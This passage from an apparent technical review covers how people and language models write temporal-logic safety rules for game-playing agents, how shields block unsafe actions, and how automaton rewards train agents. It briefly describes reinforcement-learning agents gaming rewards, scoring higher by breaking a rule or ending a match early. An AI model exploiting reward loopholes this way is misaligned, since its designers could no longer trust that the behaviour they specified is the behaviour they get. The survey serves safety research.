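| Group | Correct answers (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
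| Draw runs, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw runs, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Participants answered 65% ± 15% of the questions correctly overall. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing but did not differ significantly from one another. Only 13 to 15 people remained in each group after exclusions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, participants who drew runs spent about twice as long on the task and got a third of their answers wrong.

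In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs violated the formula they should have satisfied. But when a formula was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than participants who caught the problem. This makes sense, since three winning runs show only that blue can win. One participant had the better method of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the formula allowed it. Applying this method to draft A of the friendly-fire rule, which forbids firing while a teammate is in the line of fire, quickly reveals that an agent could fire just before a teammate steps into the line.

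The rise from 45% to 65% does not show progress, because the experiments differed in several ways. The first offered three answers, so guessing would score 33%, while the second offered two, which raised that to 50%. Someone who recognised a formula as invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit in the first experiment, but would have been marked correct in the second. The second experiment also used a different game and longer formulas (43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49). Hurley and colleagues left out four participants who had talked through their reasoning aloud and eight who had given up, which probably raised the average. The bias towards "valid" did not clearly recur, since whether a formula was valid had no significant effect on accuracy.

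### Common mistakes in LTL

These experiments show how often people make mistakes but reveal little about what they misunderstand. The best evidence on that comes from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). The project began after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, had noticed. The team gave students and researchers three kinds of task: judging whether a trace satisfies a formula, describing a formula in English, and writing a formula for an English sentence. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

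A second study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), added LTLf and new groups, including attendees of a research symposium on the subject and possibly some of their colleagues. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, with a dash where the study reported no overall percentage.

| Group | Study | Judging traces | Describing formulas | Writing formulas |
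|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 2022 | – | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 2022 | – | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, interviewed | 2022 | – | 24% | 47% |
| 31 engineering students, before a lecture on LTL | 2024 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 engineering students, after the lecture | 2024 | 20% | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students on a course using LTLf | 2024 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course a year later | 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
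| 24 respondents from the LTLf symposium | 2024 | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the groups answered different sets of questions. The symposium respondents may have done worse than the students on the LTLf course because many of them had only 15 minutes. But every group found writing formulas the hardest task, and that is the task designers have to do. The groups with figures for all three tasks found judging traces the easiest.

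The next table shows typical mistakes in writing, translated from coloured lights to the shooting game. As before, each trace continues with empty steps.

| Mistake | Requirement | Wrong formula | What goes wrong | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing G | From a hit onwards, never fire | G(hit → ¬fire) | {hit}, {fire} satisfies it | G(hit → G ¬fire) |
| Unrestricted past | Fire at exactly one step | F(fire ∧ XG ¬fire) | {fire}, {fire} satisfies it | ¬fire U (fire ∧ XG ¬fire) |
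| Lost connection | Hold fire until a signal, and have the flag then or later | (¬fire U signal) ∧ F flag | {flag}, {signal} satisfies it | ¬fire U (signal ∧ F flag) |
| Extra G | Hold fire until the signal | (G ¬fire) U signal | {}, {signal}, {fire} violates it | ¬fire U signal |
| X taken to cover several steps | Never fire at three steps in a row | G ¬XXX fire | {}, {}, {}, {fire} violates it | G ¬(fire ∧ X fire ∧ XX fire) |
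| G taken to skip steps | Fire at every other step, starting with the first | G(fire ∧ X ¬fire) | every trace violates it | fire ∧ G(fire ↔ X ¬fire) |

The most common mistake in the 2022 study was leaving out G, which happened in at least one answer to every writing question. People seem to assume that a rule always applies unless stated otherwise, as it would in English.

Specialists also made the "exactly one step" mistake. In the 2024 study, the 14 people who made it included some of the symposium respondents. They apparently took F to refer to the *first* shot, but it can refer to any shot, including the last of many. The correct formula in the table also needs a change for matches that end. Under LTLf, its X rules out a single shot at the last step, so the designer has to write ¬fire U (fire ∧ ¬XF fire).

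An extra G can mislead experts in another way. Greenman and colleagues report that students often wrote (G red) U ¬red. Any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies this formula, because U is true immediately if its right-hand side is, but Greenman and colleagues describe it as unsatisfiable.

"Until" causes most of the trouble in reading formulas. About half of the 57 logic students, and nine of the 11 interviewed, treated φ U ψ as if ψ might never happen, which is what W means. Others thought φ must become false when ψ becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how English encourages this second reading in some sentences but not in others. If a robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination, most people expect the motor to stop there, but a robot that won't leave the dock until its battery is full may stay there afterwards.

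People often overlook how the end of a finite trace affects what a formula requires. For example, G(fire → X(¬fire ∧ X fire)) requires every shot to be followed by a pause and then another shot. If the agent fires at all, no match that ends can satisfy this formula, because the last shot would need another one after it. In seven answers to the equivalent question about a red light, respondents missed this and stated only that the trace needs at least three steps.

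Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 judgements of traces and found that people had more difficulty recognising violations than satisfaction. This resembles the bias towards "valid" in capture the flag, although the 2022 participants had all studied LTL and judged only one trace at a time.

### A tutor built on the mistakes

One obvious remedy is better teaching. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), describe a free website that generates multiple-choice questions from the catalogue of mistakes. It starts with a random formula, such as G(engine → F headlight), and puts it into English: whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later. It then creates wrong answers by introducing typical mistakes:

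- engine → F headlight, without the G
- G(engine → headlight), without the F
- F(engine → headlight), with the wrong operator in front

A learner who picks a wrong formula sees a trace on which it differs from the correct one. Later questions focus on the learner's mistakes, and after five wrong answers the tutor also explains the most likely misconception.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. Misunderstandings about where G applies accounted for 29% of the errors. Choosing a formula from a list is easier than writing one, so these users were not necessarily better than the students who got 47% of their written formulas wrong. The tutor may also have caused some errors, because it translates unusual formulas word by word, rendering one as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds".

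Prasad and colleagues do not report whether people write better formulas after using the tutor. It is also unclear whether such practice would help with validation, because someone may know what each operator means and still fail to think of the one plan that satisfies a formula but loses the game.

### Translation by language models

If writing formulas is the hardest part, a designer could leave it to a language model. These models rarely make mistakes in the notation, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe this contrast in their evaluation, *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*.

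*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that combines a neural network with rules that keep its output grammatical. While 93.7% of the system's formulas were well formed, only 27.8% were equivalent to the correct formula. On the same test, three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) got between 13% and 15% right when given five examples, and less than 10% without examples. Results were better for requirements from real projects. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements (44%) for two aerospace systems without examples.

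All three general-purpose models date from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested more recent models with a few examples in the prompt and found their accuracy "already practically significant". The remaining errors can be hard to spot. One wrong formula looked like an ordinary "if this happens, do that" rule but did not match the requirement. A survey from the same month, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), found no study with a translation error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. If a wrong formula goes into a model checker, the designer may receive a proof that an unsafe plan is safe.

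Timing is a common source of error. One of the aerospace requirements did not state that the system needs time to set an output after entering a mode, and GPT-4o's formula required the output immediately. The same mistake in the shooting game would turn "the agent's shots must not hit teammates" into G(fire → ¬ally_hit_by_me). This formula checks for a hit at the moment of firing, but the shot takes two steps to land.

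*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested several models on 1,475 formulas. The models did worse on formulas that were longer, more deeply nested or needed a larger automaton. The length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. This fits with the human mistakes, since specialists got the formula for "fire exactly once" wrong even though the phrase is only three words long.

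The benchmarks also have problems. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) notes that several methods had reported promising accuracy on existing collections, and it adds the task of connecting the propositions to concrete things in a given setting. *LTLGuard* (2026) found that a standard set of hard examples includes the requirement "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". This requirement has no clear meaning, so no translation of it can count as a real failure.

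More importantly, a clear English sentence can still have several reasonable translations. "Never shoot a teammate" produced four drafts, and a benchmark that stores one of them as the correct answer would mark the other three wrong. A stronger model will make fewer logical mistakes, but someone still has to specify which draft the designer wants.

### Judging traces instead of formulas

People find it much easier to judge a trace than to write a formula, and several new tools take advantage of this. If two formulas are not equivalent, at least one trace satisfies one and violates the other. A program can find such a trace and show it to the designer, who decides whether the agent should be allowed to behave that way. Prasad, Austen and Fisler (2026) built PICK, a tool that does this for several candidate formulas, which may come from a language model, and uses the designer's decisions to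 eliminate candidates.

The four drafts of the friendly-fire rule show how this works. Draft A forbids firing while a teammate is in the line of fire, B forbids anyone's shot from hitting a teammate, C forbids only the agent's own shots from doing so, and D forbids any hit on a teammate two steps after the agent fires. Two questions may be enough to choose between them:

1. The agent fires with a teammate in its line of fire, and the shot misses. Is this acceptable? If so, draft A is out.
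2. The agent fires at an enemy, and another player's shot hits a teammate two steps later. Is this acceptable? If so, drafts B and D are out, which leaves C.

A stricter designer might answer "no" to the first question, leaving only draft A. The next question could be about a case that draft A permits, in which a teammate steps into the agent's line of fire after the shot and gets hit. If the designer rejects this too, no draft is left, and the requirement needs a new formula, in this case A ∧ C. The designer would not have seen this as clearly from a list of four formulas.

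In a user study reported by Prasad and colleagues, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL used PICK to choose among formulas that participants had written in the earlier studies of mistakes. Each question had three to nine candidates, and the median number of traces people had to judge ranged from 8 to 13. They found that judging traces worked significantly better than looking at the candidate formulas. The tool also helped people notice when none of the candidates was right.

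The method depends on traces that people can understand. Mendoza and colleagues (2026) note that distinguishing traces often involve many variables, and that existing methods may need about as many traces as there are candidates. They designed ARTEMIS to reduce this work by using simpler traces. No such method can detect a faulty labelling function if the designer sees only labels, but showing a replay of the match next to the labels would help.

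### Learning a formula from answers

A program can also search for a formula without starting from a set of candidates. In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024), a language model proposes a formula from a description and example traces, and a second program corrects it to fit the traces better. The researchers themselves judged that 16 of 17 corrected formulas captured the original intent.

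Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, let the program choose the examples. It works as follows:

1. A teacher labels about ten traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size that agrees with these labels, and takes one of the shortest as its hypothesis.
3. It compares the hypothesis with a rival from the list, finds a trace on which they disagree and asks the teacher to label it.
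4. It deletes every formula that disagrees with the new label and repeats step 3 until no rival can be distinguished from the hypothesis.

Suppose a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else, written as G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). At one point, the program learning this formula shows the teacher the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}. The teacher rejects it, which eliminates formulas that only require a delivery at some later point. The program found the right formula after 16 labels with one hint in ordinary language, and after 20 without it.

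The full method identified all 36 target formulas in the experiments, including 16 in small game environments such as a taxi simulation and a maze with a locked door. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for arbitrary traces and 12.5 in the games. But the targets were small, with at most seven parts, counting each operator and proposition, and the program was given each target's size to within one part. The largest targets had up to 5.1 million candidate formulas, and allowing one more part raised the number to 31 million in a test run that took 70 seconds.

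The teacher in these experiments was another program that never made a mistake, but people do. If someone mislabels 3% of traces, a set of 16 labels has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁶), and a single wrong label removes the correct formula from the list. When the program narrowed its search using incorrect hints about what the formula requires, it found the right formula in only 58 of 100 attempts on arbitrary traces. Incorrect hints did no harm when they were less specific and the program used them only to decide which rivals to compare first. Roy and Huang leave a study with real users for future work.

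A quicker version compares the hypothesis with only three rivals before stopping. In the game environments, it ended with the wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs. Testing each wrong formula on 60 random runs of the game exposed only three of them, because random play rarely reaches the situations in which the wrong formula and the right one differ. A designer who watches an agent play and sees no disagreement with the formula therefore has little evidence that the formula is correct.

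Even the full method can't distinguish between formulas that are true in exactly the same runs of a game. In the taxi simulation, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them" are two such formulas, because a taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. It doesn't matter which one the program returns as long as the game stays the same. But suppose the program learns the friendly-fire rule in a game where bullets pass through teammates. No run contains a hit, so no question can distinguish G ¬hit from ¬hit, which covers only the first step. If the program returns ¬hit and the designer then uses it in a game with friendly fire, the agent may shoot teammates from the second step on.

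## Blocking unsafe actions during play

At each step, a shield determines which actions could lead to a violation and blocks them, however little the agent has learned. A monitor, by contrast, reports a friendly hit only after it has happened. Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield before training starts, from a safety formula and a rough model of the game.

### Building a shield for a corridor

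Suppose the agent stands at the end of a corridor and can fire along it. A side passage of four cells leads into the corridor. Cell 0 lies in the line of fire, and cells 1, 2 and 3 lead away from it. A teammate in the passage can stay put or move one cell per step. At each step the teammate moves first, and then the agent fires or holds its fire. A shot lands two steps later and hits the teammate if they are in cell 0 at that moment. The agent can't fire again while a shot is in the air. The formula is G ¬hit.

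The construction has five steps:

1. Turn the formula into an automaton. For G ¬hit this is a monitor with two states, which moves from "fine" to "broken" at the first hit and stays there.
2. Write an abstract model of the game that contains only what matters for the formula. Here a state consists of the teammate's cell and the status of the shot (none in the air, landing in two steps, or landing in one step), which makes 12 states. The model must allow every move the teammate might make, but it does not need to include how likely each move is.
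3. Combine the two, so that each state of the product pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton. This gives 24 states. Nothing that happens after a hit matters, so the 12 broken states can merge into a single state called *hit*, which leaves 13.
4. Treat the product as a synthesis game, in which the environment controls the teammate and the agent loses if the play ever reaches *hit*.
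5. Remove *hit*. Then remove every state in which the teammate has a move after which all the agent's actions lead to a removed state. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

In symbols, let next(g, m, a) be the state that follows g when the environment makes move m and the agent takes action a. Let W₀ contain every state except *hit*. Then

Wᵢ₊₁ = { g in Wᵢ : for every m there is an a with next(g, m, a) in Wᵢ }

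The set W at which this process stops is the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a hit forever. In the corridor it takes two rounds to find W:

| Round | Shot | Teammate's cell in the removed states | Why the agent cannot prevent a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lands in one step | 0 or 1 | The teammate can be in cell 0 when the shot lands |
| 2 | lands in two steps | 0, 1 or 2 | The teammate can move to a state removed in round 1, and the agent can't recall the shot |
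| 3 | – | none | – |

Seven states remain. In four of them no shot is in the air, so the agent can stay safe by never firing. In the other three, the shot will land before the teammate can reach the corridor.

The shield allows an action a exactly when next(g, m, a) is in W. Holding fire is always allowed. Firing is allowed only if the teammate is in cell 3, because W contains no states in which a shot has just been fired and the teammate is nearer. Draft A, which forbids firing only while a teammate is in the line of fire, would also allow firing with the teammate in cell 1 or 2.

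Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the same foresight with a water tank that must not overflow at 100 litres. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres per second, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The synthesis game for the tank has 602 states, which is too many to solve by hand but easy for a computer. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) report in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that computing time is proportional to the size of the game graph, and that the best current methods can handle models with billions of states.

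### Worst-case teammates and impossible formulas

A teammate in cell 2 would have to run towards the line of fire for two steps in a row to get hit. The shield still blocks the shot, because the model allows these moves and contains no information about how unlikely they are. The shield would block every shot if the passage were one cell shorter, or if the agent had to commit before seeing the teammate's latest move, because the teammate would then have three moves before the shot landed instead of two. In either case, the agent would satisfy G ¬hit vacuously, because it could never shoot.

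The shield is no stricter than its model requires. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that for every action it blocks, there is a game consistent with the model in which that action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can eliminate. To allow more shots, the designer has to supply a more precise model or accept some risk.

Sometimes the process removes the starting state as well. The formula is then unrealisable, meaning no strategy can guarantee it, so there is no shield to build. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement if possible, but the formula and the model are worth checking for mistakes first. Draft B, which says that no shot by anyone ever hits a teammate, is unrealisable if the enemy can shoot a teammate whatever the agent does. The fault there is in the formula, because it covers other players' shots. Even G ¬hit is unrealisable if the model lets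 the agent's gun go off by accident. If guns in the game never do that, the fault is in the model.

A faulty formula can still be realisable. Draft D forbids any hit on a teammate two steps after the agent fires, and an agent can always satisfy it by never firing. A shield for D therefore exists, but it blocks every shot if enemies can hit a teammate at any time. The designer should check what a shield allows in ordinary situations as well as whether one exists.

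Adding a task with a deadline, such as "reach the flag within 30 steps", would expose some of these problems, because the combined formula is still a safety formula. Without a deadline, the shield can keep the agent out of states from which the flag is unreachable, but it cannot force the agent to reach the flag. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination.

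### Listing safe actions or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. When the teammate is in cell 2, the preemptive shield's list contains only "hold fire", while the post-posed shield replaces "fire" with "hold fire".

A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept such a list, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that do. A post-posed shield works with any agent, including one that has finished training, but it is difficult to decide what the agent should learn from a blocked shot. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalising the blocked action or giving it the reward that its replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may keep trying to fire at every opportunity because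 it is not penalised for doing so. The shield has to stay in place after training under either option.

The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this in a 15 × 9 grid where a robot had to visit two regions without hitting the walls or another robot. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for blocked ones found the best route.

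Neufeld's Pac-Man agent encountered its supervisor only after it had learned to play. Shielding during training avoids this problem, but the learner's input must include the shield's state. In the corridor, for example, it must include whether a shot is in the air. With that information, the game and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so algorithms that are guaranteed to find an optimal policy in such processes keep that guarantee.

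The method also worked in Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. The shield enforced two rules. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The agent learned from the screen, while the shield read depth, oxygen and divers from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. However, these rules hardly conflict with scoring points, unlike a rule against firing in a shooting game.

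### Shields that tolerate some risk

Suppose the designer has observed that, at each step, the teammate moves towards the corridor with probability 10%, moves away with probability 10%, and otherwise stays put. A shot fired with the teammate in cell 2 then hits them with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A probabilistic shield can apply either of two common rules to this number.

Könighofer and colleagues allow an action if the risk after it is at most a fixed threshold ε. The risk is the probability of a violation within the next h steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their δ-shield allows action a if

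δ · risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any available action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it allows up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

| Teammate's cell when the agent fires | Probability of a hit | Absolute shield | Threshold ε = 2% | δ-shield, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | allowed | allowed | allowed |
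| 2 | 1% | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| 1 | 17% | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| 0 | 82% | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The δ-shield is no more permissive than the absolute one here. Holding fire has no risk, so a limit of twice the minimum risk is still zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in its experiments, where a risk-free policy always existed and the δ-shield blocked every risky choice for any δ.

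The relative rule makes more sense when every action is dangerous. If ghosts are closing in on Pac-Man and his safest move has a 20% risk, a fixed 2% threshold would block every move, while a δ-shield always allows at least the safest one.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in Pac-Man, where a violation meant that a ghost caught Pac-Man. They first recorded how ghosts moved in small mazes, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was, and turned the counts into probabilities. Their model left out the food, which has no effect on whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. For one maze this cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². A model checker then calculated the risk of each move over the next ten steps. Pac-Man gained 10 points per food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught him. The table shows the results over 300 training games.

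| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 | 5.5 hours |

The shield helped a great deal, but it did not make Pac-Man safe. He cleared the smallest maze in 84% of games, but the ghosts caught him in the other 16% and in every game in the largest maze. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding him. The learner was also very simple, with only three input features, and it had only 300 games to learn to avoid ghosts on its own.

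A strict shield can also stop Pac-Man from making progress, for instance if the last pellets are in a part of the maze that ghosts often visit. Jansen and colleagues therefore lower δ when progress stalls and restore it once progress resumes. This helps the agent finish, but it relaxes the safety rule when the rule most hinders progress.

Könighofer and colleagues simulated a drone that had to deliver a package without crashing into buildings. In each cell, there was a 5% chance that the wind would push it off course. A shield that allowed no risk (ε = 0) made the drone take the long way round a building. When the shield allowed a risk of 3% or 5% over 20 steps, the drone flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and collected more reward than it did with no shield or with the zero-risk shield.

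### Limiting the total risk

Neither rule limits the risk over a whole match. With ε = 2%, the agent in the corridor may fire every time the teammate is in cell 2, and the small risks add up. The risk calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, but nothing makes it do so.

Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are games in which no shield can both keep the total risk within the limit and leave alone every agent that respects it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent starts in the north tower or the south tower. In either tower, it can hold its fire or take a shot that is certain to hit a teammate. The limit is a 50% risk of a hit. An agent that shoots in only one tower, whether north or south, meets this limit, but one that shoots in both has a risk of 100%.

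When the agent is in the north tower and about to fire, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the south tower. Blocking the shot can therefore interfere with an agent that meets the limit, while allowing the shot in both towers can let through one that exceeds it. This problem doesn't arise when the limit is zero, because any risky choice in either tower then breaks the rule.

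Heck and colleagues respond by giving up some freedom for the agent. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, a program goes through the choices the agent wanted to make and adds each one to the allowed set, provided that even the riskiest policy the enlarged set permits stays within the limit. The order matters, since choices added early can use up the allowance for better ones later. In a drone task with a 20% limit, an agent trained without regard for safety had a 24% risk of crashing:

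| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute shield | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield with an additive allowance | 24% | 100% |
| Online shield | 16% | 54% |

The additive version allows some risk even where the safest action has none, but here it had no effect. Heck and colleagues describe δ as hard to tune.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) offers a different solution, in which the agent has a budget equal to the total risk it may take. With each action, the agent must state how much budget it will have in each possible next state, and the average over those states can't exceed the current budget. In the tower game, an agent with a budget of 50% can assign 100% to the north tower and 0% to the south tower before the coin toss. The shield then allows the shot in the north tower and blocks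 it in the south tower. This avoids the impossibility result because the stated budgets give the shield information about the path not taken.

In the corridor, an agent with a 5% budget uses 1 percentage point when it fires with the teammate in cell 2. If the shot misses, (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.99 ≈ 4.04% is left. The agent can take five such shots before the shield blocks the sixth.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the risk over time instead. It trains one policy to earn reward and a recovery policy only to minimise the probability of a violation. An action goes ahead if switching to the recovery policy immediately afterwards would keep the risk below that step's limit. Otherwise the recovery policy takes over. The limits for all steps add up to at most ε. If ε is 1% over 1,000 steps, an even split allows 0.001% per step, which would block the 1% shot in the corridor even if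 the agent had taken no risks before. The budget method would permit the shot, since unused budget carries over.

### Joint and separate shields for several agents

If the teammate is also a learning agent, a single shield can control both. In the corridor, this joint shield could let the agent fire no matter which cell the teammate is in, because it can make the teammate leave or stay out of the line of fire until the shot has landed. The shield could not control a human teammate, so the worst-case calculation would apply again.

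In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues built joint shields for pairs of robots that had to cross a grid without colliding. When a combination of actions is unsafe, the shield changes as few of the robots' actions as possible. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots, and on these maps the researchers could not build a joint shield for more than two.

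Their alternative is to divide the map into regions, each with a separate shield. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides permit it, and otherwise stays where it is. On four maps, pairs of robots trained without a shield still collided occasionally, while pairs with either kind of shield never did. In two tasks with four agents, training without shields over 20,000 episodes led to about 207 collisions in the first task and 14,419 in the second, compared with none under separate shields. However, the unshielded agents earned higher rewards in the second task.

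ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried raising the penalty for collisions instead of blocking unsafe actions. With one learning method, this did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two of the maps the robots stopped trying to reach their targets.

Separate shields can be too restrictive at borders. Suppose one robot wants to enter a cell that another is about to leave for the next region. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the first region's shield has no information about whether the second robot will be allowed to leave, so it stops the first robot even when the move would have been safe. In their method, shields merge when agents come close and split when they move apart. If all the agents gather, the result is again a joint shield, which requires just as much computation.

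Friendly fire would be harder for separate shields to prevent than collisions. Two robots can collide only if they are close together, but a bullet may cross many regions before it reaches a teammate, and the shields of all those regions would have to coordinate.

### What a shield guarantees

With an absolute shield, every run satisfies the formula, whatever policy the agent follows and however little it has learned, if four conditions hold:

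- The model allows everything that can happen in the game.
- The labels are correct.
- The starting state is in the winning region.
- The game executes only actions that have passed the shield.

Under these conditions, the agent also always has at least one allowed action.

The first condition is the most demanding. If the teammate picks up a speed boost and can now move two cells per step, they can get from cell 3 to the line of fire before a shot that the shield allowed lands. The proof still holds because its guarantee does not cover such runs. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system automatically wins the synthesis game as soon as the environment does something the model excludes.

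Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of every state labeled "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly. The proof also doesn't establish that the formula expresses the intended safety requirement, so a correct shield will enforce the formula even if it is the wrong one.

A probabilistic shield also needs a model with the right probabilities, which the designer often has to estimate. Suppose the designer observes 200 of the teammate's moves from each cell and sees 20 towards the corridor. The estimate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 15%. The risk of a shot with the teammate in cell 2 could then be 0.15² ≈ 2.3%, above the 2% threshold, instead of 1%. With 2,000 observations and 200 moves towards the corridor, the upper end of the interval falls to about 11.4%, and the risk to 1.3%.

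Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield on such intervals and assume the worst values within them. They chose intervals that are 95% certain to contain the true probabilities, and if they do, the total risk stays within the budget. They compared this shield with one that treats the estimates as exact, in Pac-Man and two other environments, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The shield based on exact estimates often failed to meet the safety requirement with small or moderate numbers of samples. The shield based on intervals met it throughout, and its rewards approached those possible with known probabilities as the samples increased. But each test measured safety over only 15 episodes, with three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

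The cautious method needs enough samples. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the safety requirement. The designer also needs a simulator that can try every action in every relevant state. Even a large sample can't prove that an unseen event is impossible, so the designer must know either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for those that do. The probabilities must also stay the same. If the teammate is still learning, earlier samples may no longer describe how they move.

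Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery method has three versions, each requiring less prior knowledge than the last. If the probabilities are known, the method guarantees safety from the first training step. If it has to estimate them during play, the guarantee is statistical. In the third version, the agent learns the risk of each action directly, without a model. Its guarantee is only that the estimates eventually converge, so the agent may hit teammates while still learning. They also combined the method with DreamerV3, a neural-network system that learns to predict how a game will continue. This reliably reduced violations, but the guarantee requires the network's predictions to be well calibrated.

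## Training agents to satisfy a formula

A shield blocks unsafe actions, but the agent behind it may never learn to avoid them. A designer can instead turn the formula into a training signal and let the agent learn to obey it. This requires no model of the game and also works for formulas that are not safety properties, such as F flag. But the trained agent may still break the formula, and the signal may reward something slightly different from what the formula requires.

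### Rewards from an automaton

The monitor for (¬fire) W identified, or "hold fire until the target is identified", moves from *waiting* to *released* when the agent identifies the target, or to *broken* if the agent fires too early. For training, the designer runs this monitor beside the game and adds its state to the agent's observation. If the game is in state s and the monitor is in state q, the agent observes the pair (s, q). Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, use a construction of this kind, in which the pairs change as follows:

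after action a, (s, q) becomes (s′, δ(q, L(s′))) with probability P(s′ | s, a)

L is the labelling function, and δ gives the monitor's next state. The game is unchanged, but the agent can now learn to hold its fire in *waiting* and shoot in *released*, even if the screen looks the same in both.

The designer then attaches a reward to each transition of the monitor, which turns it into a reward machine, an automaton that outputs a number at every step. The U version of the formula, which also requires the agent to identify the target eventually, uses the same monitor with different rewards:

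| Transition | Reward for (¬fire) W identified | Reward for (¬fire) U identified |
|---|---|---|
| waiting → waiting | 0 | 0 |
| waiting → released | 0 | 1 |
| waiting → broken | −1 | 0 |
| any step after that | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, a run under W receives a total reward of −1 if it violates the formula and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is minus the probability of a violation. Under U, the expected total is the probability of satisfying the formula. In both cases, the policy with the highest expected reward is the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

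Adding the game's own points to the reward can make violating the formula score higher than satisfying it. Suppose a match lasts ten steps, each shot earns 1 point, and identifying the target takes the first three steps, during which the agent isn't allowed to fire. An agent that obeys earns 7 points. An agent that fires from the start earns 10 minus the penalty, which is applied only once because the monitor never leaves *broken*. The penalty therefore has to exceed 3. Some designers instead end the match at the first violation, which would leave the disobedient agent with 1 point. But if the game deducts points for every step, the agent may score higher by breaking the rule to end the match early.

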